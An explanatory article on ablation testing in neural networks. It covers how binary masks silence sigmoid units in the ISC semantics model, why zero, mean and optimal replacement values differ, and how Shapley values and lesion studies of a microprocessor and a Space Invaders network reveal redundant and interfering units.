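# Binary ablation masks on sigmoid units: testing which units a neural network needs

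## Units, activations and what an ablation test asks

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small computing elements, called units, that pass numbers to one another. An ablation mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each unit in some part of a trained network. A 1 leaves the unit's output unchanged, while a 0 replaces it with zero. Researchers test which units the network needs for a task by comparing how well it does the task with and without the mask.

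Ablation tests are useful because a unit's activity doesn't reliably show whether the network needs it. When a unit is strongly active every time a network does some task, the network often needs that unit, but sometimes silencing it changes nothing. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) developed a way to tell these two cases apart in a small network of sigmoid units, by turning the scores of all possible masks into a probability distribution over masks.

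### How a mask acts on a sigmoid unit

A unit receives numbers from other units. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and usually the bias too. The total, x, can be any number, positive or negative. A sigmoid unit then converts x into its output with the function

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A total of 0 gives an output of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Large positive totals push the output towards 1 and large negative totals push it towards 0, but it never reaches either. This output is the unit's activation. Units that take input from the same sources and send output to the same destinations form a layer, and the activations of a layer with d units are a list h of d numbers between 0 and 1.

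The mask m is a second list of the same length as h, and the ablation is the element-wise product m * h, which multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of m. If h is (0.95, 0.88, 0.10, 0.60) and m is (1, 0, 1, 1), later layers receive (0.95, 0, 0.10, 0.60). The trained weights do not change. Every later unit computes its usual sum, with one term now zero.

A toy example with invented numbers shows why we can learn little from a unit's activation about whether the network needs that unit. Three sigmoid units, each with an activation of 0.9, feed one output unit through weights of 4, 0.1 and −1. The output unit has a bias of −2 and should be on, which means an output of 0.5 or more.

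| Silenced unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| the one with weight 4 | −2.81 | 0.06 |
| the one with weight 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| the one with weight −1 | 1.69 | 0.84 |

The three units have identical activations, but removing each one affects the output differently. The output drops sharply without the unit of weight 4, barely changes without the unit of weight 0.1, and improves without the unit of weight −1. In a network this small, one could predict these effects from the weights. In a network with several layers and thousands of outputs, a unit's effect passes through many sums and sigmoids, so it is more practical to silence the unit and run the network.

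### Observing and intervening

Recording a network's activations while it runs is a way of observing it. Nam and colleagues point out that these recordings mix variation that matters for the task with variation that does not, and that the usual measures for comparing activation patterns, such as Euclidean or cosine distance, include both kinds.

The claim that a network needs a unit is about what the network would do if that unit were silent. Recordings of the intact network cannot establish this, because the unit is running in all of them. Its activity may go along with correct answers only because both depend on the same input. In an ablation test, the experimenter silences the unit and keeps the input and weights the same, so any difference in the output comes from the silencing.

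*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical account of how simple causal models can describe complicated networks, defines a "hard intervention" in a way that fits the mask exactly. A causal model consists of variables, each with a rule (a "mechanism") that sets its value from the values of the others. A hard intervention replaces the rule of a chosen variable with a constant and leaves the other rules alone. A zero in a mask does this to a unit's output, replacing "the sigmoid of the weighted sum" with "always 0". Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because anyone who has the weights can measure and set every small variable precisely. As Geiger and colleagues remark, nobody can do this with weather, brains or economies.

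### Needed, interfering and incidental units

Silencing a unit can make a task go worse, make it go better, or make no difference, and Nam and colleagues sort units accordingly.

A unit is needed if silencing it lowers performance. In the idealised example, a needed unit has to stay near 1 for the network to do the task, and setting it to 0 brings performance down to chance. An interfering unit keeps performance at chance while it is active, and silencing it lets the network do the task. An incidental unit may be just as active as the other two, but the network does equally well whether it is on or off. Needed and interfering units are both causally relevant to the task, even though interfering units harm performance.

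Most real units will have an effect somewhere between nothing and a collapse to chance, so which units count as incidental depends on how small a change one is prepared to ignore. A unit may also be necessary for one task and incidental to another. The label depends on the measure of performance too. In the toy case above, the unit with weight −1 pushes the output away from the right answer, but the output counts as on with or without it, so the unit is incidental under a score that only counts correct answers. If the total had been a little lower to begin with, the same push would have made the answer wrong.

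A mask can test whether a group of units is necessary or sufficient for a task. The group is necessary if performance falls when its units are silenced and the rest of the network runs. It is sufficient if performance holds when its units run and the other units in the layer are silenced. For the first unit in a layer of four, the mask (0, 1, 1, 1) tests necessity and the mask (1, 0, 0, 0) tests sufficiency.

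Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Suppose two units, each with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 4, feed an output unit with a bias of −2. With one of them silenced, the output is still 0.83, so either unit is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the weights are 3 and the bias is −4, the output is 0.80 with both units but 0.21 with only one, so both units are necessary and neither is sufficient. With only two units, silencing one tests both whether it is necessary and whether the other is sufficient. In a larger layer the two tests need different masks, and silencing one unit at a time does not show whether any unit is sufficient by itself.

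Researchers who study circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, largely look for parts that are sufficient for that behaviour. Geiger and colleagues describe the aim as finding a minimal circuit that preserves the behaviour when ablation removes every connection outside it. A mask on one layer supports only the weaker claim that the units it keeps are sufficient when all the other layers remain intact.

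### How little an ablation result asserts

Geiger and colleagues also spell out the small claim that an ablation experiment makes about a network. A causal model of behaviour alone needs only two variables, an input and an output that depends on it. An ablation study adds one binary variable, Z. The output is what the intact network produces when Z is 0, and the altered behaviour under ablation when Z is 1. This coding is the reverse of a mask's, where 0 marks the silenced unit. The model's only arrows run from the input and Z to the output.

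This model has no variable for the information that the silenced units carry. Z records only whether the units are working, not what they represent, such as "large" or "small". Geiger and colleagues conclude that an ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but cannot describe how. An ablation counts as removing a particular concept only if it degrades the behaviour that depends on the concept and leaves other behaviour unchanged. If silencing a unit ruins a network's answers about size, the unit might carry size information, but the result would be the same if it only supplied a constant input that the correct output units need to turn on.

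Claims from an ablation test should also be modest because a damaged network runs in a condition it may never have met in training, so some of what it does may be a reaction to the damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which compares the errors of damaged language models with the language disorders of neurological patients, accepts this and treats its results as a controlled stress test, rather than inferring from them what the damaged component normally does.

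### Lesions in brains and in early networks

The reasoning comes from the study of brain lesions, where a behavioural deficit after damage to a region counts as evidence that the region takes part in the behaviour. Researchers soon applied it to connectionist networks, the neural networks that psychologists built as models of the mind. In early experiments, they often disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces this finding, known as graceful degradation, to work of 1987 and 1988. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice took a network trained to map written words to meanings and, as Guest and co-authors recount, damaged it by cutting connections, removing units or perturbing activations. According to *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), the damaged network produced visual and semantic errors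 together, as patients with deep dyslexia do. (Reading RIVER as "ocean" is a semantic error.) Much later, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the approach to image recognition networks to find out how they organise what they have learned.

### The Integrated Semantics and Control model

Nam and colleagues tried their masks on the Integrated Semantics and Control (ISC) model, a network from the same psychological tradition. Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues built it, in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control*, to study how people retrieve the knowledge that suits a situation. For example, someone who has to carry a piano downstairs thinks of its weight, while someone who wants to play it thinks of its sound. The model receives an item and a task, and should turn on only the features that are true of the item and relevant to the task. For "mouse", it should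 output only "small" when the task is about size, and legs, eyes, whiskers, head and so on when the task is about parts.

The training data come from the Leuven Concepts Database. About a thousand people listed properties of everyday things, and other participants then judged which properties applied to which things. Giallanza and colleagues kept a property for an item if more than half of the raters endorsed it, and added names, category labels and sizes. That gave 2,896 features for 350 items. The features fall into 36 classes, such as behaviours, functions, materials and external parts, and each class is one task.

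Nam and colleagues describe the 350 items as animals. Giallanza and colleagues describe them as living and nonliving objects from 13 categories, including fruits, vehicles, tools and musical instruments as well as birds and mammals. Both papers use the same database, with the same numbers of items and features, so "animals" looks like a slip in Nam and colleagues' later paper, though it doesn't affect the method.

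The version that Nam and colleagues trained has these layers:

| Layer | Units | Source of its input |
|---|---|---|
| Item input | 350 | the experimenter, who turns on one unit per item |
| Task input | 36 | the experimenter, who turns on one unit per task |
| Item layer (context-independent) | 64 | item input |
| Task layer | 24 | task input |
| Context-dependent layer | 64 | item layer and task layer |
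| Output | 2,896 | item layer and context-dependent layer |

All the layers listed below the two inputs in the table use the sigmoid. The item layer represents what the network has learned about a thing regardless of the task. The context-dependent layer combines this with the task layer's activations to fit the output to the task. The masks are applied to the 24 task units.

The network was trained simultaneously to predict all the features of an item, to predict only the features that belong to a given task, and to predict no features under a null task. Nam and colleagues added the null task, which sets all 24 task activations to zero and makes zero the correct output for every feature of every item. The network therefore has to keep its output units off unless the task layer contributes input, and it learns to do this mostly through strongly negative biases on those units. An ordinary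 task has to overcome these biases to turn a feature on.

Training ran for 150 passes through the data, with 29,550 weight updates on batches of 64 item-task pairs. That is 197 batches per pass, just enough to cover all 12,600 combinations of 350 items and 36 tasks. The original ISC model was trained on 7,057 valid combinations until its worst error fell below 0.1, so results from one version may not carry over exactly to the other. Nam and colleagues trained ten separate copies and analyzed all of them.

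Giallanza and colleagues had already found evidence that the task representation reshapes how the network represents items. Distances between items in the context-dependent layer correlated at 0.52 with distances between the same items in their task-relevant features. The correlation was 0.38 for the item layer, which receives no information about the task. This comparison does not show which task units produce the effect.

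Most networks have no separate task layer. Nam and colleagues concede that choosing a model with one might seem to limit a method they intend for networks without one, but they defend the choice as a way to test the method on a model they understand well. The task layer receives no input from the item, so its activations depend only on the task. In the size task, for example, the 24 units take the same 24 values whether the item is a mouse or a robin. Excluding the null task, 36 such lists of values describe all of the layer's activations in a given copy of the network. Each unit therefore has one fixed activation per task, which the experimenter can compare with the effect of silencing that unit across all 350 items.

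## Why the mask goes after the sigmoid, and what zero stands for

The masks on the ISC model's task layer multiply the units' activations, which are the sigmoid's outputs. A mask could instead zero the incoming signal (the weighted inputs without the bias) or the summed input to the sigmoid. Each choice gives the unit a different activation, and only a zero after the sigmoid turns it off.

For example, a unit with an incoming signal of 3 and a bias of −1 has a total input of 2, so its activation is σ(2) = 0.881. It feeds a downstream unit through a weight of 4, and the downstream unit's bias and other weighted inputs add up to −2.

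| What the zero multiplies | Unit's activation | Downstream total | Downstream output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (intact) | 0.881 | 1.52 | 0.821 |
| the activation, after the sigmoid | 0 | −2 | 0.119 |
| the summed input, before the sigmoid | σ(0) = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| the incoming signal only | σ(−1) = 0.269 | −0.92 | 0.284 |

Masking a unit after the sigmoid sets its output to 0. Setting its summed input to 0 instead leaves the unit half on, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. Removing only the incoming signal leaves the bias in place, so the output is the sigmoid of the bias. All three are hard interventions in the sense of Geiger and colleagues, but they fix the unit at different constants.

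The placement of the mask matters even more for a quiet unit. A unit with a summed input of −4 has an activation of 0.018, and masking that input to zero would raise the activation to 0.5. A mask that is supposed to silence units would make every unit with a negative summed input more active.

Masking a unit after the sigmoid has the same effect as cutting all of its outgoing weights. A downstream unit receives the weight times the activation, and this product is zero if either factor is zero. In the ISC model, each task unit feeds 64 context-dependent units, so one zero in the mask is equivalent to cutting 64 connections. Cutting only some of them would be a finer test, because the unit would still influence the other units it feeds.

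### Zero means different things for different units

Ablating a sigmoid unit sets its activation to zero, the "off" end of its range. The unit could not have produced exactly zero itself, but it could have come arbitrarily close.

A tanh unit has the same S-shaped curve as a sigmoid unit, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Zero is therefore the middle of its range and corresponds to a sigmoid activation of 0.5. A ReLU unit outputs its summed input if this is positive and 0 otherwise, so zero is an ordinary output that it produces whenever the summed input is negative. Both functions turn a summed input of 0 into an output of 0, so masking the summed input has the same effect as masking the output, whereas a sigmoid turns a summed input of 0 into 0.5.

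Zero is harder to interpret in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, because its components pass along vectors whose entries can be positive or negative and have no fixed limits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value in language models because nothing makes it a neutral state. Zero can still be a common value, however. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) studied neurons in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and found that most had activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero. A minority were centred elsewhere, and at least one had two peaks, neither at zero. Zeroing is therefore a small change for most of these neurons but can be a large one for the minority.

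For weights, zero may be close to the average. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* compared setting weights to zero with setting them to their overall mean, and the size of the resulting shift in the model's output typically differed by only about 2%.

Even for a sigmoid unit, a zero can carry information. Suppose a unit is on for large things and off for small ones. If an experimenter zeroes it while the network processes an elephant, later layers receive the value that normally goes with small things. The network loses the information that the elephant is large and also receives something close to the information that it is small.

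### Why zeroing misses units that have to stay off

Replacing an activation h with a constant a changes a downstream unit's summed input by w(a − h), where w is the connecting weight. With a = 0, the size of the change is |w| × h. Zeroing a unit that is nearly off therefore changes little, even if the network would fail the task with that unit on.

For example, suppose a unit has an activation of 0.02 and a weight of −6 to a downstream unit. The downstream unit should be on, and its other inputs add up to 1.5.

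| Unit's activation | Downstream total | Downstream output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (intact) | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 1 | −4.50 | 0.01 |

The network gets this answer right only because the unit's output is close to 0. Setting that output to 1 switches the downstream unit off. A mask of zeros and ones can't reveal this, because a 1 in the mask leaves the unit's output unchanged rather than setting it to 1. A 0 in the mask makes almost no difference, so by that test the unit appears incidental.

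To find such units, an experimenter would also have to set activations to 1. This changes the downstream total by |w| × (1 − h), which is large when the unit's activation is near 0 and small when it is near 1. Setting a unit to 1 tests whether the task needs it to stay inactive. Zeroing only tests whether the task needs the unit's activity, so Nam and colleagues' masks will probably miss a potentially harmful unit that training has already turned off for some task.

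Other things being equal, zeroing an active unit removes more than zeroing a quiet one, so some of the link between activity and measured importance comes from the test itself. Quiet units can still test as important. With a weight of 100, an activation of 0.02 adds 2 to a downstream unit's input. The limit of |w| × h also applies to each downstream unit separately, and small shifts in 64 units can add up in the layer after them. Silencing several quiet units at once removes the sum of their contributions.

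### Other values to put in a unit's place

Researchers have tried several alternatives to zero:

- Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the activation that the unit had on another input.
- Noise ablation usually adds random noise to the activation.
- Peak ablation, which Pochinkov and colleagues proposed, sorts a unit's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin.
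- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage.

Li and Janson introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) and set out a way of comparing the others. They call an ablation "total" if the replacement carries no information about the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, but adding noise is only partial because the result still contains the original activation.

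A total ablation can hurt performance through deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value itself, either because later layers treat the input as a different one or because the value conflicts with what the other components carry. Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component's value is replaced with the one for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

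Optimal ablation aims to leave as little spoofing as possible. The constant is

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the network's normal output for an input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is a loss that measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over the inputs. No other total ablation can produce a smaller average loss. A method that draws its replacement at random has a loss that averages over the losses of the constants it draws, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it. There is no formula for a*, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, starts from the mean over the task's data and takes up to 1,000 steps.

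Under some conditions the mean is already the best constant. Li and Janson show that this holds when the rest of the network responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared distance. A sigmoid downstream breaks the first condition. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 0.05 on 80% of inputs and 0.95 on the other 20%, and that it feeds a downstream unit through a weight of 10, with other inputs of −5. The intact downstream output is 0.011 or 0.989. The replacements then compare as follows, with squared error in the downstream output as the loss:

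| Replacement | Value | Downstream output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.007 | 0.193 |
| Peak | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.191 |
| Mean | 0.23 | 0.063 | 0.174 |
| Resampled | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.011 or 0.989 | 0.306 |
| Optimal | 0.365 | 0.207 | 0.153 |

Resampling does worst here, even though it uses only values the unit actually takes, because drawing the wrong one makes the downstream unit produce a wrong output with high confidence. The optimal constant is a value the unit never takes, and it works by setting the downstream output to its average.

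Li and Janson measured these differences in the early language model GPT-2-small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". They ablated 156 components one at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. They attribute all of the excess over optimal ablation to spoofing, which would mean that about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zero rather than from the missing information.

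Zero ablation also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little besides the names. The correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

Pochinkov and colleagues found much smaller differences between the constants when they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in four transformers. The language model Mistral 7B normally picked the right next token 60% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 51% with peak values, 50% with means and 48% with zeros. In an image model, the differences between the three were within the noise. Resampling was usually much worse, and lowered Mistral's accuracy to between 18% and 27%. But they took the resampled values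 from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, which is harsher than drawing from ordinary inputs.

### States the network never met in training

The usual objection to zero ablation is that performance may collapse because the zeros put the network in an unfamiliar state, rather than because it has lost the unit's contribution.

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) gives a clear recent example of how zeroing can overstate what a model needs. It studies registers, which are extra vectors that some image models process along with the patches of an image. A model called DINOv3 needed register-like values in those positions, but not the values that belonged to the particular image. Setting the registers to zero cut its accuracy at classifying images from 62.0% to 25.4%, but accuracy stayed at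 62% when the registers held their average values, random noise with the same mean and variance, or values shuffled in from other images.

The substitutes did not always preserve accuracy. The same models have a vector that summarises the whole image and does carry information specific to it. When Parodi and colleagues replaced that vector with either zeros or its mean, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

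*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's output into its mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A sigmoid unit that is always at 0.9 and feeds a weight of 4 adds a steady 3.6 downstream, much as a bias would. Zeroing it could badly damage the network's performance, but replacing it with its mean would change nothing. Whether the network "needs" this unit therefore depends on whether supplying a constant counts as a need. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero ablation, partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. However, it treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

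The choice between zeros and means can also make little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) silenced the five attention heads that mattered most for grade-school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on those problems fell by 40.6 points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 points when they were replaced with means, a difference smaller than the spread between samples. Silencing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Presumably most of what the five important heads contribute varies with the input, so both methods remove it.

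The alternatives to zero don't fully answer the objection. Each can give a unit a value that is normal for that unit, but the combination with the other units' values may still be new. Suppose two units are never on together, and their activations are always either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). Copying the first unit's 0.9 into the second state gives (0.9, 0.9), which never occurs normally. Zeroing the first unit in the second state gives (0, 0.9), which is much closer to a state that does occur.

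Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural states fill a disc of radius r, swapping one coordinate between two points on its edge can produce a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same happens for almost any shape. The exception is a box aligned with the units' axes, where each unit can take any value in its range whatever the values of the others.

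Li and Janson accept that nearly any change to an internal component produces a new combination of values, since the other neurons in a layer usually nearly determine the value of any one neuron. They consider this harmless if later layers respond to the replacement as they would have responded to the original. Grant and colleagues likewise call a new combination harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the computation. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which may produce the expected behaviour by a route the network doesn't normally use, or if it changes behaviour in ways the test doesn't check.

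This worry also applies to optimal ablation. Li and Janson concede that their constants might activate a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task, though they think it unlikely that a model would keep many spare mechanisms for a complex task. So zeroing tends to overstate the importance of components, while a well-chosen constant could understate it, and it is hard to tell which has happened in a given case. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows for a real network which interventions succeed for the right reason.

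Another answer is to train the network so that zero does stand for absence. Dropout does this by zeroing random units during training. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation then measures deletion accurately, but they warn that dropout changes the network being studied. It encourages the network to spread each computation over many units, which makes any one unit's function harder to isolate.

The ISC model's null task trained it to turn on no features when the task layer is all zeros. A mask that silences all 24 units therefore puts the network in a state it was trained on, and each additional zero moves the task layer towards that state. This makes zero a more natural choice here than in most networks. But the null task didn't train the network on partly zeroed task layers, such as one with half of its units off.

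### What a mean would do in the ISC model

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of ablation in an image model, lists the reference distribution among the choices that researchers often leave unstated. For a mean, this is the set of inputs one averages over. In the ISC model, the choice of inputs determines whether mean ablation has any effect.

A task unit's activation is the same for every item in a task, so a unit at 0.9 in the size task also has a mean of 0.9 over that task. Replacing its activation with this mean therefore changes nothing, and neither does resampling from another item in the same task. Optimal ablation, as Li and Janson define it, also changes nothing, because the unit's own value reproduces the network's normal output exactly and no constant can do better. By their definition, leaving the unit alone would count as a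 total ablation, since within one task its activation carries no information about the input.

To use a mean instead of zero, an experimenter would have to average the unit's activation over several tasks, for example all 36. If that mean were 0.3, the test would lower the unit's activation from 0.9 to 0.3 in the size task and raise it from 0.02 to 0.3 in a task where the unit is normally near zero, so it would partly cover the case that zeroing misses. But this test measures whether the task needs the unit's particular value rather than a typical one. A unit with an activation of 0.9 in every task would look incidental because its mean is also 0.9, even if the network fails without it.

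Nam and colleagues use zero, which tests whether the network can do the task without the unit's activity. Zero also needs no reference set or fitting. Li and Janson's optimal constants depend on which components are ablated together, so a study that silences units in many combinations would need new constants for each combination.

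## One unit at a time or many together

The simplest ablation study silences one unit, measures performance, restores the unit and moves on to the next. For a layer with d units, this uses only d of the 2^d possible masks, each with a single zero. The other masks can provide new information because units interact, so silencing several together can do a different amount of damage from the sum of their separate ablations. Even with two units, single ablations can identify the wrong unit as important or fail to identify either.

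### Redundancy and reversal

The table below gives invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a network's performance under all four masks on two units.

| Units kept | Mask | Redundancy | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| unit 1 only | (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| unit 2 only | (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

When two units are redundant, either one is enough on its own. Ablating them one at a time therefore makes both look unimportant, even though performance collapses when both are ablated together.

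In the reversal case, silencing unit 1 alone ruins performance, silencing unit 2 alone has no effect, and silencing both brings performance back to 0.95. The network needs unit 1 only when unit 2 is not silenced, because unit 1 prevents the harm that unit 2 would otherwise do. Single ablations alone would suggest that the network needs unit 1 and that unit 2 is incidental.

Sigmoid units produce this pattern when one cancels another. Suppose both units have an activation of 0.9 and feed an output unit that should be on. The output unit has a bias of 3, and the weights are 6.6 from unit 1 and −6.6 from unit 2. The two contributions cancel, so the output is σ(3) = 0.95. Removing unit 1 lowers the output unit's total input to −2.94 and its output to 0.05. Removing both units returns the total input to 3 and the output to 0.95.

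In the Sprague effect, which neuroscientists first described in cats, damage to one brain region disrupts a behaviour and further damage to another region partly or completely restores it. Nam and colleagues cite such reversals as a reason to test combinations of ablations.

Genes can be redundant, with one backing up another. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) used a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes to measure how much single knockouts miss. Removing genes one at a time identified 131 that contributed to growth, while removing them in combinations identified 215. The 131 genes found by single knockouts accounted for up to 96% of the total contribution, so the genes they missed were minor.

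Single knockouts did much worse when Deutscher and colleagues looked at the production of individual substances, such as particular amino acids, instead of growth. For some substances, they revealed only 20% of the contributing genes, which made up only 40% of the total contribution. Single knockouts probably did better for growth because it requires all the substances at once, so any gene that is essential for one of them is essential for growth. Single knockouts easily reveal these essential genes because they have no backup.

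Single ablations give a unit with a backup the same score as a unit that does nothing. Deutscher and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a gene with a backup is less important because the organism can lose it safely, but a unit can be less important than one without a backup and still do something.

### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can be used to score each unit from the results of many combined ablations. Lloyd Shapley
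 introduced it in a 1953 paper as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) applied it to lesions and other disturbances in a method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The parts of the network are the players, and a group's worth is the network's performance when that group is intact and all the other parts are silenced.

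Start with every unit silenced and switch them on one at a time, in some order. Each unit changes the performance by some amount when it comes on, and this amount depends on which units are already running. The Shapley value of a unit is the average change over all possible orders. For n units,

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S is the set of units that come before unit i in the order, S ∪ {i} is the same set with unit i added, and v is the performance when only the units in the set are running.

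Two units have only two possible orders:

| Order | Redundancy: unit 1 | Redundancy: unit 2 | Reversal: unit 1 | Reversal: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1, then unit 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unit 2, then unit 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

In the redundancy case, whichever unit is switched on first raises performance from 0.05 to 0.95, and the other adds nothing. Each gets half the credit, whereas single ablations gave them none. In the reversal case, unit 2 lowers performance by 0.90 if it is switched on first, and unit 1 then restores it. If unit 1 is switched on first, neither unit changes performance. Unit 2 therefore has a negative value, which marks it as an interfering unit, although silencing it alone had no effect.

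The Shapley value is the only way of sharing out the credit that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the performance with all units running minus the performance with none.
- Symmetry: two units that are interchangeable in every combination get the same value.
- Null player: a unit that never changes performance in any combination gets 0.
- Additivity: if a performance measure is the sum of two others, each unit's value is the sum of its values on those two.

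For the redundancy table, two of the axioms give the values without any averaging. Efficiency requires them to add up to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and symmetry requires them to be equal, so each is 0.45. In the reversal table, the values add up to 0 because the network does equally well with both units and with neither.

Authors state the axioms differently. Game theorists usually set the worth of the empty group to 0, so the values add up to the full performance. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* subtracts the worth of the empty group explicitly, and the tables here require that subtraction. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, give a practical use for additivity. Hospitals that cannot share patient data could each compute the values of a model's units on their own patients and then add up the results.

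### Sampling the orders

The number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of units. Nineteen units have 19! orders, or about 1.2 × 10^17. Researchers therefore estimate the average by drawing orders at random, recording the change that each unit makes in each order, and averaging over the sample. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it doesn't tend to come out too high or too low, and sampling more orders makes it more precise.

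*Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, a study of stroke patients, describes the sampled version of Keinan and colleagues' analysis as suitable for systems of up to about 100 parts. A thousand sampled orders can be enough, since in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* the values from 1,000 orders had a correlation of 1 with those from 10,000.

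Another approach is to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed laser ablations of eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of ablated and intact pairs. A statistical model trained on these predicted the other 225. It explained 65% to 80% of the variance in tests on combinations left out of its training. One pair, ASH, had a negative Shapley value for moving towards attractive chemicals, so removing it would, on average, improve this behaviour. Kaufman and colleagues note that later experiments linked ASH to the avoidance of toxic chemicals.

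Ghorbani and Zou handled much larger networks by skipping unnecessary measurements. A large network with only a few units running usually performs so badly that adding one more makes almost no difference, so they assumed the change was zero instead of measuring it. They also stopped sampling a unit once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. This let them rank the 17,216 filters in the image classifier Inception-v3, where a filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. They removed filters by fixing each one at its mean output rather than at zero. Removing the top 10 lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

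### The lesioned microprocessor

Neuroscientists can rarely check what they conclude from lesions, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

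Jonas and Kording removed single transistors and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped some games but not others. Removing some of these stopped only one game, so a researcher who relied on lesions might mistakenly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

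Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game happens to need an operation that the others don't, so no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. The lesion result is correct, but it is weak evidence of what the transistor does and probably won't generalise to a fourth game. They thought lesions would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic at every step, instead of running a whole game.

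### An evolved network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, took the microprocessor study as a warning about removing parts one at a time. They set out to compare single lesions with combined ones in a network small enough to understand afterwards. Their network plays Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons are inputs, labelled with negative numbers, and six are outputs, one for each possible action. The inputs carry a compressed description of two screen frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving.

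An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by varying its connections and their weights and keeping the networks that scored best. The resulting network plays poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,652 for a human. Its average fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag replaced the screen input with random numbers, so it does use what is on the screen.

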